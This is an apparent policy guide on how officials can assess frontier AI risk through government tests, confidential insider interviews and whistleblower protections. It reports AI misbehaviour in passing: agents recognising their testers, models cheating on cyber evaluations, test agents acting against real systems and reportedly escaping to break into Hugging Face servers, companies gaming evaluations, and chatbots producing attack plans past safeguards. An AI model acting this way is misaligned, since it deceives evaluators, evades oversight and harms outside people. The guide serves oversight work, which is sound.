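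But many organisations have no one on duty at night. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. Officials could see that badly defended networks were in danger without knowing exactly how well the model would do against a good security team.

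### Measuring a gap in months

CAISSI's published tests instead measure how far Chinese models are behind American ones. In April 2026, CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anyone can download this model, so sceptics can repeat the work. CAISI used several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and combined the results into one measure of capability. It compared this with the same measure for the best American models released over time, and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. It was nonetheless the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

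A gap in months is easy to understand but also easy to misread, because it depends on how fast the leader is moving:

gap in months = difference in score ÷ points the leader gains each month

Suppose the best American model is 15 points ahead of the best Chinese one, and American scores have risen by just under two points a month. The gap is then about eight months. If American scores had risen twice as fast, the same 15 points would be a gap of only about four months. A minister might then think that China was catching up, even though it was still 15 points behind.

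The gap also depends on the subject. AISI found that on hacking alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. An official planning cyber defences should probably use AISI's figure, since it is a rough estimate of how long defenders have before criminals can download an ability that only a few companies control today. Defenders may have less time than that, because companies use models internally before releasing them.

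CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. In a 21-page report, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model when it came out, though behind the leading American models. The report drew partly on Z.ai's own test results. Officials should check which figures in a government evaluation the government measured and which it took from the developer.

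Benchmarks have another weakness, even when the government does all the measuring. According to the trade site ExecutiveGov, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its likely accuracy on similar questions. A model that gets 90% of 200 chemistry questions right might do noticeably worse on the next 200, so testers who report only the 90% will seem more certain than they should be.

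### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, GAO's investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They used the same versions as any customer, with the safeguards on, and had no access to company records.

Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) describes how GAO set up the tests. GAO used usage statistics to pick the four most popular platforms as of April. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios, one an attack meant to cause mass casualties and the other an attack on the electricity grid. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and identified them by letter instead of name in the results.

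All four platforms produced plans that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted every time but did not stop the platforms from producing the plans. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It concluded that the information was not new, but that the platforms could turn it into a workable plan in hours rather than weeks or months. Company officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety.

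GAO's tests are a good way to find out whether safeguards work in practice, because the companies could not prepare for them and GAO examined the products that people use. AISI's test of Zero Energy could not have shown this, because AISI had turned the safeguards off. However, GAO could not tell how much more information the models could have provided than they did.

Nobody can use the results to rank the companies, because each platform was tested on only one scenario and GAO identified the platforms only by letter. Four successes by trained investigators don't show how often an amateur would succeed. The claim that AI saved weeks or months would be stronger if another team had tried to write the same plans without it.

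GAO had already written in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, so the result can't have surprised it much. The covert tests gave Congress specific cases to raise with the companies. But the public did not see the findings until 18 November, by which time the companies had had about half a year to change their models and safeguards. GAO could make the method more useful by repeating the same scenarios every few months, so that Congress could see whether safeguards were improving.

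### Why finding nothing proves less

One successful break-in shows that a model can get into a network, but ten failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would almost certainly get in at least once, at a total cost of $5,000 if each attempt cost $50. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a defender may notice the first few, but a determined attacker can usually try more often than a testing institute can.

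Testers may also underestimate what a model can do. AISI has found that letting models use more computation raises their measured ability and sometimes changes the measured rate of progress. In the April test, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so AISI expected it to do better with more. An official who reads that a model failed a test should ask how much computation and time it had, and what tools it could use.

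A model may make a test unreliable by recognising it and hiding an ability. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in a sealed test environment had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the operators was, despite AISI's efforts to prevent this. The agent did not necessarily change its behaviour, but it had the information it would have needed to do so. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more generally that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

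Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. AISI measures progress partly by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend and scored nearly 100% on the tasks.

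Once a model gets almost everything on a test right, testers can't tell how much better the next model is. This may already have happened with Zero Energy, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it in every completed run. They might be equally good at hacking, or GPT-6.2 Astra might be far better.

Reassuring results can also go out of date quickly. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI later tested the same model on a network with stronger security than AISI's earlier simulations, and the model captured the network in every run it completed. The targets were different, so the two results may both be correct. But AISI's result would have contradicted the broader claim that "GPT-6 Astra can't attack secure networks."

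Customers may not use the version that the government tested. The developer can train the model further after the test, or a customer can give it better tools than the testers gave it. Evaluators should therefore state the exact version and date, and officials should ask for a new test after any big change.

Alarming results need checking as well. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model cheats if, for example, it finds the answer in a file that the testers left behind instead of breaking into the system. The score then overstates its hacking ability, and testers have to read records of what the model did to detect the cheating. A new test is even less help in checking an insider's claim that a company gamed its evaluations, because the gaming may have left no trace in the model.

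More realistic tests can also be more dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which AISI gave agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people and systems. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, added tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and was ready to resume most testing by 1 October. Officials got no new results from those tests during the pause.

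### Who the testers answer to

A government institute can run an excellent test and still mislead people if someone else controls what it reports. Concern about this at CAISSI grew in autumn 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISSI about six months earlier.

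Some critics of the request that CAISSI officials report informally to a White House office fear that the administration could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money. CAISSI could use the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It could also use more stability, since one director lost the job within days of being hired in April and the next resigned after a few months.

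The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It replied with a statement about the president's AI task force, the risk report he had commissioned, and "continued U.S. leadership on SI". The statement did not address whether White House officials can change CAISSI's findings.

Nobody has shown that they have changed any. Both news reports rely on unnamed sources, but The Information cited White House and Commerce Department officials, while the Associated Press spoke to two former officials. The stories therefore probably have different sources, which makes the basic claim of closer White House involvement fairly credible.

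CAISI would have a conflict of interest even without this arrangement. NIST says CAISI's job includes protecting American technologies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and ensuring that the United States dominates international AI standards. The same staff judge how good and how safe Chinese models are. This is a bigger problem for secret tests of unreleased American models, which outsiders can't repeat, than for tests of a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, which foreign researchers can download to check the result.

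CAISSI still publishes some work. NIST lists a CAISSI publication on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and the November draft guidance on uplift. But the models in CAISSI's recent published assessments are all Chinese, and in August Congress began asking why it had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing. An American official who wants a published government test of GPT-6.2 Astra has to use a British one.

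An official who receives a CAISSI result can ask for the testers' draft, the raw scores, and the name of anyone who changed the conclusions. If the final version is much more reassuring than the draft, the official should ask the testers whether they agree with it.

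## Confidential interviews with company insiders

An engineer may know that a safety team asked for another month of testing and got a week. If an executive refused the request in conversation, no document records it, and no test of the finished model will reveal it. An assessor can learn about it only from someone who was there, and that person may talk only if the assessor promises not to name them.

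Gladstone AI used such interviews for its 2024 report to the US State Department. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) describes thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people, including "formal and informal contacts" at frontier developers. Egan reports in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that Gladstone spoke to technical and leadership teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.

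The 200 people interviewed included company insiders, officials from three governments, staff of cloud companies and AI safety organisations, and outside experts on security and computing. Harris and colleagues don't give the number of insiders in their executive summary, so an official who cites "200 interviews" as evidence about life inside the companies is claiming more than they did.

### What the insiders told Gladstone

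Many of the complaints were about weak protection against theft. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes the report's claim that "by the private judgment of many of their own technical staff", security at many of the companies could not resist a sustained attempt by a sophisticated attacker to steal their work. Gladstone thought that such attempts would probably succeed unless the government helped the companies, and might have succeeded already. Staff at one company apparently often joked that their weak security did more for America's adversaries than the adversaries did themselves. Gladstone's technology chief, Edouard Harris, told that story in a social media thread quoted in *On the Gladstone Report* (Mowshowitz, 2024).

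Perrigo describes several other complaints. One person blamed their company's "lax approach to safety" on its wish not to slow down. Another thought their company lacked the means to keep control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as a person. The company expected to build AGI fairly soon.

An expert with "direct knowledge" of one company's practices judged that the company was gaming its evaluations. A developer that knows the test questions in advance can train a model to pass them. This training may teach the model to hide a dangerous behaviour without removing it.

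Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that some insiders were extremely worried about how managers' incentives affected important decisions. Many of them thought they would lose their influence over later decisions if they went public. Confidential interviews let them report their concerns and keep their jobs.

### Deciding what to ask

Assessors should first list the facts they need and cross out any they can get another way, because each interview puts someone at risk and a busy engineer may agree to only one. They don't need to ask how well a model hacks, because AISI can measure that. The interview is better used to ask whether the company's testers had time to test the model thoroughly, which results they left out of the system card, who can copy the model's files, and whether an objection ever reached the chief executive.

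Interviewers should ask everyone a few questions in the same words. If one interviewer asks about "safety failures" and another asks "how testing went", the first will probably hear more about failures, even if the companies are equally careful.

### Choosing whom to ask

An assessor needs to interview technical, security, policy and leadership staff, as well as former staff. Harris and colleagues don't explain in their executive summary how they chose people or checked what they heard. Jeremie Harris gave a partial account in GZERO Media's interview *Avoiding extinction*. He said Gladstone already knew who the field's main contributors were and had spoken to many of them. He added that it tried to reach every important group with an informed opinion, including sceptics about AI risk, and talked to executive, policy, safety and capabilities teams at the leading companies.

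Confidential interviews are a sensible way to collect a wide range of arguments, but a poor measure of how common a worry is, because people who agree to talk may differ from people who don't.

Suppose a company has 1,000 staff and 100 of them are worried about safety. Half of the worried staff agree to an interview, and so do 5% of the other 900. The assessor interviews 50 worried people and 45 others, so about 53% of the interviewees are worried, compared with 10% of all staff.

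The size of the error depends on how much more willing the worried staff are to talk:

odds among interviewees = odds among all staff × (share of worried staff who talk ÷ share of other staff who talk)

The odds here are the ratio of worried to unworried people. Among all staff that is 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Worried staff are ten times as likely to agree to talk, so the odds among interviewees are 10 to 9. A bigger sample would not help. At a company ten times the size, the assessor could interview 950 people and still find that 53% were worried.

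In practice the assessor won't know how willing each group is to talk, and so can learn very little about the whole company from the 95 interviews. At least 50 of the 1,000 staff are worried, but any number of the 905 who did not talk could be worried too, so the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 95.5%.

Gladstone very likely had this problem. Jeremie Harris told Perrigo that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their companies would avoid catastrophe. Edouard Harris wrote that many technical researchers "came forward" on condition of anonymity. Contented engineers had much less reason to do so. The authors also had friends at the companies. This must have helped them get honest answers, but friends often hold the same opinions.

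Selection bias affects claims about particular events much less. If one engineer accurately reports that an AI agent ran all night with nobody monitoring it, that happened even if 900 colleagues refused to be interviewed. Confidential interviews are therefore much better for finding events and reasons than for estimating percentages.

Assessors can still reduce the bias by picking some names at random from public sources, such as author lists on research papers, and trying hard to reach those people. They should record how many people they approached and how many refused. They should be careful about asking each interviewee to suggest the next, since a worried engineer will probably suggest other worried engineers.

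### What staff and leaders know, and what they want

Each person at a company sees only part of it, and almost everyone has something to gain from how an assessor judges the risk. The reasons in this table are possibilities to ask about, and none of them shows that a person is lying.

| Person | Knows first-hand | Possible reasons to overstate danger | Possible reasons to understate it |
|---|---|---|---|
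| Safety researcher | Which tests the company ran and how they went | More money and influence for safety work | Owns shares; wants to stay trusted inside the company |
| Engineer who builds models | What the newest models can do | Pride in a powerful model | New rules could slow the work |
| Security engineer | Who can copy model files, and which break-ins the team detected | A bigger budget | Blame for weak defences |
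| Policy employee | What the company plans to tell governments | A new rule might hurt rivals more | The job is to persuade officials |
| Executive | Why the company made a decision | Danger can make a product sound powerful | Investors, lawsuits and regulation |
| Former employee | Events up to the day they left | A grievance, or a job at a rival | Still owns shares; may want another job in the industry |

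Technical staff often know what happened but have to guess why. The engineer who complained of a lax approach to safety could have seen colleagues skip a test but, unless a manager had explained the decision, could only infer that the company wanted to save time. An executive would know the reason but might prefer to tell an assessor that the test was not very informative. The assessor should ask the engineer about the test and the executive about the decision, and put less weight on the engineer's account of the decision and the executive's account of the test.

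Jeremie Harris told Perrigo that the people who follow the risks most closely, and in many cases know most about them, often have the greatest concerns. Knowing more may make people worry more. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to take a job studying its risks, so the pattern might appear even if the job taught them nothing alarming. An assessor could ask safety researchers what they believed before they joined and which observations, if any, changed their minds.

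Interviewers need to speak to security staff to support claims about a company's security. A researcher's opinion about whether spies could get in is some evidence, but much weaker than a security engineer's account of the last attempt. Harris did not mention security staff when he listed the company teams that Gladstone spoke to, although the report drew on outside security experts. "Technical staff" could include security engineers, or it could mean only researchers.

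Former employees can usually speak more freely, but what they know goes out of date. Someone who left a year ago may still give a good account of how managers treated objections, but models improve so quickly that their account of what the models can do may be badly outdated.

### Agreeing the terms

Before an interview begins, the assessor and the interviewee should agree on how the assessor may use the answers. Phrases such as "off the record" mean different things to different people, so it is safer to write the terms in full sentences. The terms should cover whether the assessor can quote the person's exact words, whether the report can name the company or the person's role, and which other officials may read the notes. The assessor should not promise more secrecy than the law allows, and should tell people plainly that talking may carry legal risks.

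Whether a report names the companies involved greatly affects how useful its evidence is. Gladstone refused to link problems to particular companies, to protect its sources (The Washington Times, 2024), so readers can't tell whether four complaints came from four companies or from one. A government might need a rule for the whole industry if the problems are widespread, but might only need to inspect one company if they aren't.

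Anonymity also makes it harder for companies to correct mistakes. When The Washington Times asked Google DeepMind about Gladstone's findings, the company replied that it took security seriously and had always put safety at the core of its work. A more specific answer would have been difficult because nobody had told the company which findings, if any, were about it.

Confidentiality also makes predictions harder to check. Egan quotes an insider's view that it would be "horribly bad" if a particular next-generation model became openly available, because its powers of persuasion might "break democracy". People can now download models far more capable than any that existed in early 2024, so this prediction might have been useful to look back on, but readers don't know which model the insider meant.

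A source may agree to let the assessor name the company to a few officials but not to the public. The assessor should offer this choice, because many sources will not think to ask for it.

### Separating what people saw, heard and believe

When an interviewee makes a claim, the interviewer should find out how the person knows. The opinion that "our security is terrible" may rest on something the person saw, such as a colleague copying model files to a laptop, or on something a friend said at lunch. The interviewer can ask what happened, when, who else was present and how the person found out, and record observations, hearsay and opinions separately.

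Gladstone's Edouard Harris told The Washington Times that an insider had relayed a conversation between an AI worker and a company's security official. The official was not concerned about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the company's work had appeared. This would be very poor reasoning, since a spy would want to keep a stolen model secret.

But Gladstone heard it second-hand if the insider was the AI worker, and at least third-hand if not. The official might have said that the lack of Chinese copies was one reassuring sign among several, and the other signs could have been left out as people repeated the story. Gladstone could have asked to speak to the AI worker, or found another way to learn how the company judged the threat.

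Some interviewers deliberately ask for beliefs. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked people to answer from their own model of the world as much as possible and to avoid deferring to others. Without this instruction, ten researchers might all repeat one respected colleague's view, and an assessor might count it ten times. The answers are still beliefs rather than observations, though, and a person can sincerely hold an independent view about a laboratory they have never visited.

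The next table applies the distinction to four of the claims that Gladstone collected.

| Claim | What a source could have seen | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A company games its evaluations | Test questions, or close copies, in the training data | The training data, with dates |
| A company could not contain an AGI | Which limits the company puts on its AI agents | Access settings and logs |
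| A sophisticated attacker could steal the models | Who can copy the files and whether an alarm sounds | Access lists; a hired team's attempt to break in |
| Staff joke that their security helps adversaries | Colleagues telling the joke | Other staff, who could confirm only the joke |

The claim about gaming evaluations is probably the most useful to investigate, because whether the training data contains the test questions is a matter of fact. Perrigo doesn't explain what "direct knowledge" meant. The expert may have prepared the data, or may have worked nearby and drawn a conclusion. The claim about AGI is the hardest to settle. An insider can describe the company's precautions accurately, but nobody had experience of containing an AGI, so whether the precautions were insufficient was a matter of judgement.

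An observation can also be true but less alarming than it sounds. Jeremie Harris told The Washington Times about staff working on their laptops at Starbucks, which many people could have seen. Working there would be a serious lapse if the laptops held a copy of the model, but a much smaller one if they only displayed text from a secure computer elsewhere.

### Asking for records and other witnesses

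Near the end of every interview, an assessor should ask what other evidence would show that the account is true. Interviewees don't have to hand over documents, and taking them could expose them to legal trouble. They can often say that a document exists, roughly when it was written and which team keeps it. A regulator with the power to demand records can then request the right one, and an assessor without that power can ask the company to share it.

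Additional witnesses are useful only if they learned about the event independently. If interviewers ask everyone "how did you find out?", whoever combines the accounts later can check this.

Readers can't trace the claims in Gladstone's executive summary very far. Harris and colleagues warn that thieves could steal advanced models and use them as weapons against the United States. For support, they cite their own earlier document, *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023). That document may contain good evidence, but it is not independent confirmation.

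Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that Gladstone held workshops where American national security officials and weapons experts looked for flaws in its analysis and recommendations. These reviewers could have found weak reasoning about how a government should respond to theft, but they were less able to tell whether a particular company left its models unguarded.

Claims can also become stronger as people repeat them. In its March 2024 report, Gladstone wrote that attackers might already have stolen models. In June, Edouard Harris told The Washington Times that what American companies were developing was "just being stolen on a routine basis". He may have learned more by then, or meant technology in general rather than whole models. But the newspaper gave no evidence for the stronger claim, so an official should not treat it as confirmation of the March one.

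### Keeping notes

Having two interviewers helps, one to ask questions and the other to take notes. They should finish the notes the same day and mark which words are the interviewee's own. If the interviewee later disputes the notes, or another witness contradicts them, the assessor will need to know whether a note such as "they never tested it" records the interviewee's exact words or summarizes a longer, more careful answer.

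Assessors should keep names in a separate file from the notes, link the two with a code, and let very few people open both. The notes can still give a source away if they include a description such as "one of the two people who objected at the March meeting." Assessors should also consider which tools they use, because an official who uses an AI company's transcription service for an interview about that company may be sending it a recording of its own employee.

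Interviewees should be able to read any quotation before publication and point out words that colleagues would recognise as theirs. They should not be able to withdraw a finding just because it has become embarrassing, and the terms should make that clear from the start.

### The authors' interests and the critics

Interviewers have interests too, which can affect whom they talk to and which quotations they choose. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* describes Gladstone as a four-person company that runs technical briefings on AI for government employees. The Harris brothers had been briefing officials on AI risks since 2021. After one set of briefings, a State Department bureau invited bids for a report on the subject, and Gladstone won the $250,000 contract. Parts of the report recommended that the government invest heavily in teaching officials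 about AI, which was Gladstone's business.

The third author, Mark Beall, had left by the time the report came out. On the day of publication, he launched a super PAC, an American political group that can raise unlimited money, to campaign for AI safety laws.

None of this makes the insiders' accounts false. Divided among three authors over thirteen months, the contract comes to only about $6,400 each per month before other costs. The brothers had also founded an AI company and told TIME that they had the industry's interests at heart. But a company that sells briefings on AI risk would probably get more work from an alarming report than from a dull one.

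The authors say the evidence persuaded them. Edouard Harris wrote in his thread that they began with "concerns, but no preconceptions" and looked for reasons to change their minds. In a later press release from Gladstone AI, he said that they had started out somewhat sceptical about regulating frontier AI, and that insiders had changed their view. These statements are compatible, since a person can worry about a danger and still doubt that regulation will help. However, he made both statements after the interviews. Assessors could make such an account more credible by writing down and dating their expectations before the first interview, then publishing them with the results.

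Gladstone's recommendations went well beyond what its interviews could support. TIME reports that Gladstone wanted Congress to ban training models with more than a certain amount of computing power, and the government to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail for offenders. Insiders' accounts of poor security are a good reason to require better security, but a much weaker reason to forbid large models, and they can't show where the limit should be.

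Gladstone suggested a limit just above the models of the time, but only as an example. A co-author later complained that critics had treated the numbers as recommendations. Harris and colleagues also concede that some recommendations "may be flawed" and that experts should vet them.

Mowshowitz is a helpful critic because he mostly agreed with Gladstone's picture of the risks. He thought the report could be good work if it helped newcomers take the problem seriously, but said it failed as an attempt to convince an informed sceptic. This seems right, because the quotations only show that some AI researchers were worried, which an informed sceptic would already have known. To change a sceptic's mind, Gladstone would have needed to publish counts, such as how many of the security engineers it interviewed thought that thieves could copy a model, or evidence that others could check.

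The State Department paid for the report but did not endorse its findings. According to its first page, the report does not reflect the views of the department or the government. The department later told The Washington Times that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might use. An official who quotes the report should therefore attribute its claims to Gladstone, not the State Department.

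### A poll about a path to catastrophe

In December 2023, Gladstone also polled some insiders, whom Edouard Harris described as "a handful" of frontier AI researchers, about the chance that "we end up on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" during 2024. Egan describes the question differently, as how likely it was that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" that year. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone's report described the estimates as informal and likely subject to significant bias, but people can easily omit that warning when they quote the numbers.

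The two descriptions could produce very different answers. A researcher might think there was a 20% chance that companies would make a fatal mistake in 2024, but only a 1% chance that anything terrible would happen that soon.

Nobody can score a forecast of whether the world is on a path to an AI catastrophe. A researcher who said 4% and one who said 20% could both claim to have been right, whatever happened. If AI causes a catastrophe in 2035, some historians might trace it to a decision in 2024, and others to one in 2019 or 2031. If no catastrophe ever happens, the world may never have been on the path, or it may have been on it until somebody found a way off.

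Gladstone could have asked instead for the chance that an AI system would directly cause at least 1,000 deaths by 31 December 2024. Forecasters often score such answers by squaring the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event did not happen, the 4% forecast would score 0.0016 and the 20% forecast 0.04. If it did, they would score about 0.92 and 0.64.

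Even a clear question would not have shown quickly who was right. A year without a disaster has a 96% chance under the first forecast and an 80% chance under the second, so one such year would favour the first by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. After ten such years, with the same forecasts each year, the ratio would be about 6 to 1. The forecasts still differ greatly. Over a decade, a constant 4% annual chance would mean about a one-in-three chance of disaster, and a constant 20% would mean almost nine in ten.

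The range also can't show what AI researchers in general believed, because Gladstone asked only a handful and chose them itself. If it had polled five researchers at random and all five had put the chance above 1%, this would show only, at the usual 95% confidence level, that at least 55% of researchers thought so. Gladstone's sample wasn't random, so it can't support even that conclusion. The lowest and highest answers also come from just two people, and one more unusually pessimistic or optimistic researcher could have widened the range greatly.

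AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a much larger survey of AI researchers in 2023, with 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15%. The organisers took steps to reduce the bias that arises when some kinds of people are less likely to reply. Readers still can't know what the other 85% thought, but they do know how many people didn't reply. An assessor who wants a percentage for the field should start with a survey like that, and use confidential interviews to find out why a company insider would say 20%.

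### Interviews that the company arranges

METR tried authorised interviews in 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It had access to much more written evidence than an employee could safely have brought to a confidential interview. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its internal teams, and sample data from its tests for misaligned behaviour.

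METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in writing, for example that nobody had trained the model in a way that silently reduced a relevant ability. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers and so could not simply repeat them. METR separately asked Anthropic to let its staff read the answers, so that anyone who noticed a mistake could object. Both ideas are sensible, but the interviews need to come first, because staff who have read the answers could repeat them.

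Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on Slack, its internal messaging system, and let METR privately contact the volunteers and other employees to arrange one-to-one interviews. By the time METR published its review, it had managed to interview only one person, whose beliefs did not substantially contradict the company's answers.

One interview is a weak check. If 10% of the relevant staff knew something that contradicted the company, an interview with one randomly chosen employee would miss it 90% of the time. METR would have needed 29 such interviews for a 95% chance of reaching at least one person who knew, and that person would also have had to be willing to talk about it.

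METR learned more by following up on a written answer. Anthropic had first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure is dangerous because it can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning, where people look for them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

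A confidential interview might easily have missed this. Anthropic seems to have made an honest mistake, and an employee who had made the same mistake would have repeated it, believing it was true. To find it, someone had to check how the company had trained the model.

METR still depended on the company for some facts. Anthropic told it that nobody had reported a sabotage-related breach of the company's safety policy. That could mean staff had seen no breaches, or that those who had did not want to tell their employer. METR also could not directly verify some of the figures it received on how much computing power had gone into the models.

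Employees are usually less free in an authorised interview, even when the conversation is private. A manager may be able to guess who volunteered, so worried staff may decide not to. In the invented company of 1,000, suppose that only 5% of the 100 worried staff volunteer, along with half of the other 900. The assessor meets five worried people and 450 others, and concludes that about 1% of staff are worried, when the true share is 10%.

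The company may also have a say in what the assessor publishes. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed the text before publication. METR understood that the purpose was to prevent leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes. Another company might demand changes to an unfavourable assessment, so an assessor should agree in advance with the company on what the company may remove.

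Gladstone's mention of "formal and informal contacts" suggests that it used both kinds of interview, but readers can't tell which quotations came from which. Assessors should label each quotation with the kind of interview it came from. If the company chose the employee, a complaint about security deserves extra attention and reassurance deserves less, because the company could have chosen someone who would speak well of it.

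Assessors who can both interview insiders confidentially and request company records should use the interviews to decide which records to request. If a confidential source says that an AI agent ran without monitoring during a test in March, the assessor can ask the company for the monitoring records of every agent test from January to June, because asking only for the March records might reveal that someone had talked.

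## Protecting insiders who talk to government

People who give confidential interviews could lose a great deal if their employer found out, and assessors owe them protection for that reason alone. Assessors also need to protect them to get good evidence, because frightened people stay silent or leave out the details that would let anyone check what they say.

### What an insider can lose

Dismissal is the most obvious danger. It is worst for people who can't easily find another job, such as foreign engineers on a common type of American work visa, who usually have at most 60 days after losing a job to find another employer. People who are rich, well known or about to leave have less to fear, so an assessor will probably hear from too many of them and too few junior staff.

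Many employees also own valuable shares. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An employee with the same shares who saw even a 5% chance of losing them would face an expected loss of nearly $100,000. Some people will therefore wait until they have sold their shares before talking to government, and by then their knowledge of the newest models may be out of date.

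The promise Kokotajlo refused to make was a non-disparagement agreement, which bars even criticism that is true and reveals no secrets. A nondisclosure agreement bars people from sharing confidential information, whether or not it makes the company look bad. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024) reports that OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC, the US financial regulator, that the company's agreements were illegally restrictive.

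Companies can also sue over trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. An engineer who is worried about a practice that is legal can't rely on it. Fear of a lawsuit also makes people vague. They may tell an assessor that "testing was rushed" without saying which test was cut short or by how many days, so the assessor can't check the claim.

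Some insiders fear losing their influence more than their job, as many of Gladstone's did. They may be the most useful witnesses because they still attend the meetings where the company makes decisions, but they have a reason to soften their criticism of colleagues whose support they need.

All of these losses are more likely if the employer can identify the source. A source worried about being identified may leave out dates, job titles and who else was in the room. Interviewers need those details to separate what the source saw from what they heard from others.

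### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. These laws work fairly well for fraud, but an AI company can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections did not cover many of the risks that worried them.

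Sayidali and colleagues give a more recent example. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether any law would have stopped OpenAI from firing them. The federal law that protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" covers only government employees.

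California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects some employees who warn of a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. But the risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that harm spread over several incidents may not count. For example, an employee who expects a model to cause ten separate accidents that each kill 20 people might not be protected, because no single accident reaches the threshold.

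SB 53's protection also depends on the kind of danger. It covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, models that evade human control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. It does not cover a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however large. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a danger exists, but LawAI worries that people will keep quiet because they can't tell whether it is big enough. New York's whistleblower law protects warnings about significant harm to even one person.

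SB 53 also protects insiders indirectly, by expanding what they can report. California already protected any employee who reported lawbreaking to the government. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so employees can now report those with the same protection. One of Gladstone's sources claimed that a company was gaming its evaluations. An employee who knew of this today, and knew that it had led the company to publish misleading claims about catastrophic risk, might be protected in reporting those claims.

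### Comparing the protections

The table compares SB 53 with a proposed federal law and the EU's rules.

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Employees responsible for serious safety risks; other employees if they report lawbreaking | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers |
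| For disclosing what? | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the law | Security lapses that could let someone steal leading AI; violations of federal law; failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
| To whom? | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and colleagues who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or managers and colleagues who can investigate | The employer, national authorities or the AI Office; the public in some cases |
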